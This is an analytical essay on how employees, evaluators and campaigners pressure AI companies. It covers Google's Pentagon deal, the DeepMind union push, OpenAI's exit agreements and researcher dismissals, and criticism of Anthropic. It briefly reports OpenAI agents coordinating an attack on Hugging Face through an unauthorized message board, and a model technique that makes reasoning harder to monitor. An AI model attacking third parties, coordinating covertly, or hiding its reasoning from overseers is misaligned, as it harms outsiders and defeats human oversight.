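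The agreement permits the use of Google's models for "any lawful governmental purpose." It provides that the models are not intended for, and the government "should not" use them for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by Transformer, pointed out that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation. He added that Google apparently has to remove technical safeguards if they prevent lawful military use.

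Google did not announce the agreement to its staff. In an internal newsletter that day, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that Google supported the emerging consensus on lawful use of AI, but he did not mention a contract. On Tuesday he defended working with governments, including on national security, as a way to help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. A spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, said Google was proud to join other leading companies in supporting national security. She also said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

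According to Turner, Hassabis insisted that Google's principles had not changed and that the company still asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner replied that Google had removed specific prohibitions in 2025 and that it cannot weigh the harms of uses it never sees. The second point is hard to answer because classified networks are cut off from Google's own. However, Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which suggests that its internal checks still have some effect when a project is obviously about weapons.

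### Did the government's threat decide the outcome?

None of Google's explanations mentions a threat, but the Pentagon had just punished the one company that refused its terms. The privacy game described earlier offers a way to see how this could matter. A company in that game concedes at most r + h, the reward plus the threatened harm, and here the concession is to refuse the contract. Suppose that refusing loses the company L in revenue and carries a probability t of retaliation costing G. The company refuses the contract only if

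r + h ≥ L + tG

Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees and the public can apply $300 million worth of pressure through rewards and threats, the contract is worth $100 million, and being blacklisted in retaliation for refusing it would cost the company $5 billion. With no risk of blacklisting, refusing costs only $100 million, so the company refuses. With a 10% risk, refusing costs $100 million + $500 million = $600 million, so the company signs. Employees and the public would have to double their pressure to change that decision.

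If the courts cut the chance of retaliation to 4%, though, refusing would cost $300 million, and the original pressure would be just enough. A lawsuit against the government can therefore make employee pressure more effective, even if it doesn't increase that pressure. The brief that Google and OpenAI researchers signed in support of Anthropic could have helped Google's employees in this way. But when Google signed its agreement, Anthropic had only a provisional order in one of its two cases. The August and September rulings came months too late to affect Google's decision, though the September ruling may discourage the next company from refusing.

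The threat probably mattered, because Google had a large government business and antitrust cases to worry about, and Turner suspects that fear of the administration explains part of the silence he met. But Google had been moving toward military work before the threat. It had dropped its promise on weapons a year earlier. In February, before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Turner cited reports that Google was close to a deal for classified use and had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work.

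The threat probably made it riskier for Google to change course, but it is less clear that Google's leaders wanted to. Anthropic's refusal also shows that a company could accept the punishment, at least if its leaders had publicly committed to limits.

### Where employees' bargaining power comes from

In a 2020 analysis, Haydn Belfield argued that activists in the AI community had benefited from a coherent shared culture and from the bargaining power that a shortage of AI specialists gave them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) summarizes his argument and cites Maven as a notable success.

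Scarce skills make employees expensive to replace and let them threaten to join a rival. Shared norms add to this leverage, because if employees quit over an ethical issue, their likely replacements may object to the same thing. But employees still have to organize. Otherwise, each may assume that nobody else would quit, and executives may never learn how many would.

The expected cost of ignoring employees is roughly the number who object, times the chance that each leaves because of it, times the cost of replacing one. To use invented numbers, if 600 employees object, each has a 1% chance of leaving, and each would cost $2 million to replace, the expected cost is $12 million. One star employee with a 10% chance of leaving, whose loss would cost $1 billion, adds $100 million. Google did pay more than $2 billion in a deal to hire the researcher Noam Shazeer and part of his company's team,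 according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Turner's decision to focus on Dean was therefore sensible, though it made everything depend on one person's willingness to resign.

Most Google employees have less bargaining power than they did in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that companies thought AI might replace engineers. Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder to organize. In 2024 it fired over two dozen employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a contract with Israel. By July 2026, 4,500 employees had signed a petition for layoff protections, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). More people signed it than signed the Maven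 petition, so Google's workers can still organize in large numbers, but many now worry about their own jobs.

The best-known researchers are still scarce. In June 2026 Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work there, left for Anthropic. In August Dean left too, and Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Turner thinks Dean's departure honored his 2018 pledge but acknowledges that no public information connects it to the Pentagon agreement. The contract was already three months old when Dean left, and a resignation threat is most useful before a decision.

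As AI systems do more of the research, companies may need fewer researchers. This would reduce most employees' leverage, though it could briefly increase that of the few who direct the systems. Some DeepMind employees told Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) that they therefore want a union soon, before companies claim that AI can replace researchers too.

### The union effort at Google DeepMind

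The push for a union at DeepMind's London office began in February 2025, after Google dropped its promise on weapons. In May 2026, a week after the Pentagon agreement, the Communication Workers Union announced that 98% of its members there had backed a bid for recognition. Other employees had not voted, so the figure does not measure support among all staff (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

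The organizers want Google to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel, restore the promise it removed, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct, and that it had worked by drawing attention to a problem until the project was more trouble than it was worth.

Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the organizers, and on November 12 the Communication Workers Union and another union, Unite, asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee for a ballot that could cover about 1,000 employees, Bot Mutiny reported. Google says it has acted in good faith and respects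 employees' right to decide whether to join a union.

Winning a ballot might not give employees a say over military contracts. DeepMind's lawyers argue that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, according to employees who spoke to Steinhorn. The campaign has also planned "research strikes," in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over DeepMind's military contracts, believes AI companies could not withstand a strike because their systems need continuous maintenance. Turner had judged that strikes would not work at Google, and neither view has been properly tested.

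Outside publicity may have helped the organizers. Liguori, a former employee, publicly criticized DeepMind's employment contracts for banning employees from ever disparaging the company, and the company is now looking to change the ban. Current employees told Steinhorn that the bad press may also have made managers more cautious about opposing the union. If they are right, Liguori's public campaign helped colleagues who had stayed. But the organizers have an interest in seeing it that way, and DeepMind researchers are scarce, which would give managers reason for caution even without the publicity.

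### Rival explanations for the two outcomes

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Pentagon agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,000 | More than 600 on the day of signing, about 1,000 later |
| Resignations | About a dozen | At least three linked to military work |
| Time to organize | Over three months, with the contract already known | About two months, mostly in private |
| Scope | One program | General-purpose models on classified networks |
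| Government pressure | No known threat | Pentagon had blacklisted a company that refused |
| Rivals | Others could take over the work | OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms |
| Google's policy | Promised afterward not to build AI for weapons | Had removed that promise 14 months earlier |
| Result | Google did not renew | Google signed |

The 2018 petition had at least four times as many signers as the 2026 letter, but secrecy may partly explain the gap. In 2018 employees knew about a contract that still had months to run, so they had time to recruit signers. In 2026 the letter became public on the day Google signed, and some employees had not heard of it.

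The agreement's scope also made it harder to oppose. Google could leave Maven without changing the rest of its business, but the 2026 dispute was, as The Next Web put it, about whether all of the company's AI technology would become military infrastructure. Because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, Google's executives could argue that refusing would cost the company money without denying the military anything.

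Google's change of policy seems to explain more than any of these. It dropped its promise on weapons, fired protesters and closed the channels employees had used to organize, all before the Pentagon blacklisted anyone. By 2026 executives probably expected protests and had decided to endure them. Employees' weaker position made that decision easier, and the Pentagon's threat gave Google another reason not to reverse it.

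The threat does not explain why Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI did. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's agreement seems to include a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, which Google's lacks. Both companies dealt with the Pentagon, but OpenAI faced a much larger backlash, with staff dissent, boycotts of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

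Employees objected at both Google and OpenAI, but only OpenAI also faced so much public anger. The comparison fits the idea that outside pressure makes insiders more effective, but it is far from conclusive. OpenAI claimed to have protected the same limits as Anthropic from the start, before the boycotts, and it has published only a small part of its contract. Google also signed two months later, when the public was paying less attention. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that, after the reaction to OpenAI's deal, Google seemed to be hoping people had moved on.

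## OpenAI employees who spoke to outsiders, 2024 and 2026

Alex Turner kept his campaign inside Google away from journalists, but some OpenAI employees spoke to outsiders. In 2024, people who had left the company helped a journalist expose its exit agreements, and within a week OpenAI dropped the terms that had kept them quiet. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says the company objected to how he had communicated with an outside evaluator.

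Both episodes concern the formal models' assumption that outsiders know what a company has offered and whether it has delivered. In practice, outsiders often have to learn this from employees.

### The exit agreements

For years OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on May 17, 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, had refused to sign, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. Because he had not signed, he could publicly confirm what the company had asked of him.

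Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He wrote that the provision embarrassed him, that he had not known about it, and that staff had begun fixing the paperwork about a month earlier. On May 22 Piper published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. In them, the company also warned a departing employee that refusing to sign could affect their equity. The next day OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise and told them it would not cancel their equity.

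Neither the insiders nor the press could easily have done this alone. Piper needed people who would risk a great deal of money to give her documents or speak on the record, and departing employees who objected in private had little to bargain with. OpenAI had insisted on the terms in private but dropped them within days of the story. This is about as close as any case here comes to executives accepting, under public pressure, a request they had previously refused.

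Altman's remark about the paperwork weakens this evidence slightly, since OpenAI might have changed the form for employees who left later anyway. It does not explain why, in the same week that the documents appeared, the company released people who had already signed. But the recent departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, had also drawn attention to the company, and VentureBeat reported that they fueled concern about its safety policies.

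OpenAI also lost little by giving up the power to cancel equity if it had never used that power. The concession did not change how the company tested or released models. Its main benefit was that former employees could speak more freely.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The signers argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable while governments lacked effective oversight. But broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside the companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

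They asked the companies for four commitments:

- Do not make employees promise to avoid criticizing the company over risks.
- Let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Let employees discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

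OpenAI had largely conceded the first point before the letter appeared. The fourth is much more demanding, because a company would have to tolerate a leak if the employee had good reason for it. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that they did not feel safe making even this general argument in public.

California's legislative staff quoted the letter in their analysis of SB 1047, and SB 53 later required large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for safety staff. Evidence that the letter strengthened the signers' colleagues inside OpenAI is harder to find. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies: executives lose interest in a safety team, its members speak out, and the company disbands the team and declares that its work is now everyone's job. If so, insiders who go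 public may lose the position they were trying to use. But OpenAI had broken up Sutskever and Leike's team before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused that.

### Why METR needs company staff

Talking to outside evaluators is a less drastic option for employees than going to the press. Evaluators can look at confidential evidence and publish a conclusion without publishing all of the evidence. But besides a copy of the model, they need someone at the company to find the right records, explain them and point out what the evaluators have missed.

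After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, carried out the investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack, which lasted several days. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

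Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI about the incidents and requested its logs. OpenAI pointed him to METR's report and other publications but did not release the logs, and he called the reply insufficient in a letter (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). METR's access gave Casar information he might not otherwise have had, but it also allowed OpenAI to offer him METR's report instead of the logs.

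Reviewers can learn a lot by talking to staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research from other fields in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not reported to senior management. It also warns that employees may censor themselves.

Fear can sharply reduce the chance that an evaluator hears about a problem. Suppose 20 employees know about one and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If a colleague's dismissal lowers each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 33%. It falls to 34% if each person's chance stays at 10% but the company lets the evaluator talk to only four of the 20.

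Companies have legitimate reasons to limit such contact. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, a person who found a weakness during a security review later used it to access data from the bank Capital One. A leak from an AI company could expose its security systems or the models themselves.

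### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

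OpenAI gave a fuller statement on October 9, after the three had responded publicly. It said a "thorough investigation" had found that they violated clear policies, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and did not link them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It has not disclosed what information the three mishandled or how.

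The researchers gave their account in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Each described a different situation:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation.
- Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
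- Balesni was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared, checked with his managers and worked in coordination with board members and senior executives. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. The researchers deny knowingly breaking a rule, but they do not dispute that Korbak and Balesni shared information with outsiders or that Wang opened the email. OpenAI could also have dismissed Korbak over what he told METR and still be right that it did not punish anyone for raising concerns. The dispute depends largely on whether OpenAI's policies were as clear in August as it later said, and neither side has published them.

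Some circumstances favor the researchers. Two of the three had worked on the same embarrassing investigation, and OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time for what sound like unrelated reasons. But a single internal investigation could easily uncover several violations, and a company that describes an employee's misconduct in detail risks a lawsuit. OpenAI has withheld the evidence that would support its account, and the researchers have an obvious interest in the conversations they describe.

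The earlier dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Sutskever and Leike's team, followed a similar course. He sent the board a memo about OpenAI's security after a serious incident in 2023. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts Aschenbrenner's claim that the company formally warned him over the memo and later told him it was why he was being fired rather than warned again. He also says the official offense was sharing a document with outside researchers after removing its sensitive details. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. Together the cases make it more likely that employees and managers at OpenAI understand its rules on outside contact differently, though the details in both come mainly from the people who lost their jobs.

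Rumors also linked the three researchers to a leak. On September 1, The Information had reported on a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source and say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

Eight days after the article, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI how the changes would affect oversight of its agents (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He may have learned about the technique from the leak, but he also noted that OpenAI had itself acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor. If the article did prompt his questions, the leak both helped an outsider press the company and made a negotiation between insiders harder.

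The researchers worry that their dismissal will make others at OpenAI afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this effect, but it could occur even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, so the simplest precaution is to have fewer. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI in the letter to set out how staff may work with external safety organizations.

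### OpenAI's new rules for evaluators

Three weeks before the dismissals became public, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." He made the pledge after Anthropic announced a similar plan (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). As in the privacy game, a rival's offer seems to have pushed OpenAI to match it.

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people to work at the company for four months and study whether models try to undermine efforts to control them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR plans to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests may have missed.

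The evaluators have far less access than an employee does. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

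Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding makes the company look bad. These terms give outsiders some warning that something is missing, although they may not learn what it is.

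The dismissed researchers wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI might use the firings to end its work with METR or limit evaluators' access. METR is still involved, so the first fear has not come true. The second looks better founded, but OpenAI might have restricted access even without the dismissals. Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing the company to admit evaluators at all. He welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of what Altman promised.

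Evaluators' access can strengthen outside pressure. In November, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research. According to NPR, the report alarmed people in the field and led some of them to call for new regulation. METR could not have done the work from public information alone.

### Employees compared with allies and advisers

Neither formal model includes a role like Korbak's. He was helping an outside organization check the company that employed him, and that company could end his involvement in a single meeting.

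| | Legislator's ally | Independent adviser or evaluator | Employee insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main income | Members or donors | Grants, donations or fees | Salary and equity from the company |
| Duty of confidentiality | Usually slight | Negotiated for each project | Broad, and often lasts after the job ends |
| If the relationship breaks down | Can lobby others or campaign in public | Loses access to one company | Loses a job, colleagues and future equity |
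| Source of information | Own research and many contacts | Company records, by agreement | Daily work at the company |

Equity gives employees a reason to be cautious about speaking publicly, even if nobody threatens them. If a researcher holds $10 million of a company's stock and a public warning lowers its value by 2%, the researcher loses $200,000. Pay packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), so the same fall in price could cost one of these researchers several million. They also have more bargaining power, and some can afford the loss.

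An independent adviser can quit and explain why, within the limits of its contract. Apollo insisted on the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it can protest without breaking confidentiality. Ordinary employees have no comparable right. They can often state a general opinion, such as that their company is moving too fast, but the unpublished facts that would persuade a skeptic are usually the company's confidential information.

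### What the law protects

In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. Since January 2026, SB 53 has prohibited retaliation against employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

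The employee can take this information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. A company cannot use a contract to prevent such reports, so an agreement like OpenAI's old one could no longer stop a safety researcher from going to the attorney general. An older California law protects employees in any role who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager, and it now covers reports that a company has breached its safety plan under SB 53.

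In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill with sponsors from both parties. As introduced, it would cover employees in any role and contractors. It would protect reports of security lapses and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law.

| Disclosure about a serious danger that breaks no law | Does SB 53 protect it? | Would the federal bill, as introduced? |
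|---|---|---|
| Safety employee tells a manager | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Yes |
| Safety employee tells a federal authority | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Yes |
| Employee in another role tells a federal authority | No | Yes |
| Employee tells METR without permission | No | No |
| Employee tells a journalist or another company | No | No |

Neither measure would clearly have helped the three researchers, even if their account is accurate. METR is a private organization, so the law does not treat it as an authority. Balesni was in contact with other companies, and Wang's case concerned reading an email rather than reporting one. The three could argue that OpenAI really dismissed them for concerns they had raised with their managers, but they would have to show that those concerns met the law's conditions and contributed to the dismissals.

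Lawmakers have some reason to draw the line here. An official can receive secret information and act on it, whereas a journalist may publish something that helps a competitor or a hacker. But California's attorney general probably has few staff who can judge whether an AI model is becoming harder to monitor. METR and Apollo have that expertise, but employees can safely bring evidence to them only on terms the company sets. A law could let employees report to approved evaluators who must protect trade secrets, much as the "Right to Warn" signers proposed.

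### Staying or leaving

The same day the dismissed researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio published an article titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He granted that people who stay have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work at the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with shipping the next model.

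Bengio wrote that he wanted to keep doing work he loved, so for years he told himself the risks were remote. He suspects that others are doing the same. He has an interest in the outcome because he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

The usual argument for staying is that a replacement may care less. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The three dismissed researchers still seem to favor staying. They wrote that safety staff see risks before anyone else and urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

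The exit agreements show what staying and leaving can each contribute. Kokotajlo gained the freedom to speak by leaving and risking his equity. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on policy, cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving later in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The next year he co-wrote the study of third-party reviews with Homewood and others. Other former employees joined experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. They would have found this very difficult to do while working there.

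The Hugging Face investigation supports staying inside the company. METR relied on a contact who understood both the models and what an evaluator needed to know, and a contact who cared less about safety might have answered only the questions METR thought to ask. But the dismissals show that this kind of influence is fragile. Korbak, Wang and Balesni lost their access without getting to decide when their departure would do the most good.

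David Robinson's resignation is harder to interpret. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which are among the main documents outsiders use to judge its models. He had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson could now say something he could hardly have put in an official report, which supports Bengio's view. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI changed anything because he left, and someone else must now decide how candid the next report will be.

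Some employees have spoken publicly and kept their jobs. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, key staff who stayed endorsed his warning, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One was Evan Hubinger, who had once managed Benton and put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Such a statement carries more weight because the speaker still sees what the company is doing. But it reveals an opinion rather than confidential evidence, so it does not settle whether OpenAI's staff could safely have told outsiders more.

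The effects of Bengio's advice would also depend on how many people took it. If one researcher leaves, the company can probably replace them, and the public gains a witness. If most safety researchers left at once, the company might struggle to test its models or assure governments that the models were safe. It might then slow down, as Bengio hopes, or release the models with less testing. Nobody has tried a mass departure like this at a frontier company.

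Benton chose a third option when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced that he would join METR. He made the move because he doubts that the public will support slowing AI down while it cannot see what happens inside the companies. At METR he can use what he knows without depending on an AI company for his salary. He will still need people at those companies to answer his questions, so his new job will be harder if too many of them follow Bengio's advice.

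## Public campaigns against AI companies

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, 2026, the day its shares began trading. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones with little human help. One protester, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic two months earlier.

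In the privacy game experiment, most players were lenient toward the self-regulating company. Anthropic has presented itself as the most responsible AI company since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Campaigners singled it out anyway, partly because of that reputation.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too powerful for its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it wants all companies to be required to do.

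A company that pauses alone loses business to its rivals. If Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is right, it also loses influence over them. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top," in which it raises the standard for others by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and he says this works much better if the company is at the frontier. But the same argument could justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead.

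In an October reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, Amodei defended the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Mowshowitz finds the two lists hard to reconcile, because if the second describes what the whole industry must do to keep AI safe, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks Anthropic's policy always paid too little attention to the harm that current AI systems do, and that the company is now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

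Anthropic still accepted some costly limits, since in the same month it refused the Pentagon's terms and lost its government business. But unlike limits on military use, a long pause stops a company from building its next model.

### The statement against Anthropic

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers wrote that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. The center also criticized Anthropic for dropping its pause commitments and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

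*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the center's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They included the leaders of PauseAI, ControlAI and CeSIA, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. CeSIA works mostly through private advice, so its director's signature suggests that distrust of Anthropic has spread well beyond the groups that organize protests.

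The lobbying charge fits only part of Anthropic's record. The company got SB 1047 softened in 2024, but Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. Calvin's complaint was about a more recent draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

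Amodei's reply to Calvin was more conciliatory than companies' replies usually are. He wrote that something would be wrong if people did not harshly criticize a company of Anthropic's size almost every day, and he agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay in releasing its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks the company had to make several of them for other reasons.

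After the statement appeared, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and repeated the argument about a race to the top. At the stock exchange, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. His promise sounds close to the one Anthropic dropped in February, but it sets no threshold, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether he had broken it.

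### Whether the criticism helps Anthropic's safety staff

A public attack on an AI company could strengthen its safety staff by giving them a business reason for caution. Anthropic, for example, recruited most of its early employees from people who worried about AI risk, and it still competes for them. If the attack makes such people less willing to join, the safety team can tell executives that the company needs to win back their trust.

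The attack could also remove the company's reward for restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restraint costs a company $40 million, praise from safety groups is worth $20 million, and a hostile campaign does $30 million of harm. Restraint then leaves the company $10 million better off if campaigners target only companies that don't show it, but $20 million worse off if they target every company.

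| Campaigners target | Result with restraint | Result without restraint | Gain from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unrestrained companies | 20 − 40 = −20 | −30 | +10 |
| Every company | 20 − 40 − 30 = −50 | −30 | −20 |
| Only companies that call themselves safe | 20 − 40 − 30 = −50 | 0 | −50 |

Restraint pays only if it protects the company from the campaign. If the safety groups also withhold their praise, the gain from restraint falls by another $20 million in every row.

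The signers could reply that Anthropic is not restrained where it matters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On that view, praise for its smaller sacrifices rewarded good branding, and withdrawing the praise makes companies earn their reputation. But rivals may instead learn that a company that never promises to pause can't be criticized for breaking that promise.

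It also matters whether a company can end a campaign by changing its conduct. The statement contains no demand that Anthropic could meet. The signers ask the public to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power," and they don't offer to withdraw the criticism if Anthropic restores its pause commitments. Safety staff would therefore struggle to argue that any particular reform would end the criticism.

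Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and also signed the statement, gave employees slightly more that they could use. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argued that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence because others would do it worse has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. He then listed what Anthropic might do to live up to its own stated views, and an employee could take that list to a manager.

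There is no public evidence yet that the statement has helped or hurt anyone inside Anthropic. An earlier episode gives a better idea of what public criticism can achieve. Anthropic's Fable 5 model had hidden safeguards that restricted requests related to building frontier AI. Fortune (2026) reported that after researchers complained, the company made the safeguards visible in June 2026, so users would see when an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in Fable 5's place.

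The critics won disclosure within days, but Anthropic kept the safeguards. Some critics wanted fewer restrictions. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai suggested that everyone except the company with the best model should be free to use it for frontier research.

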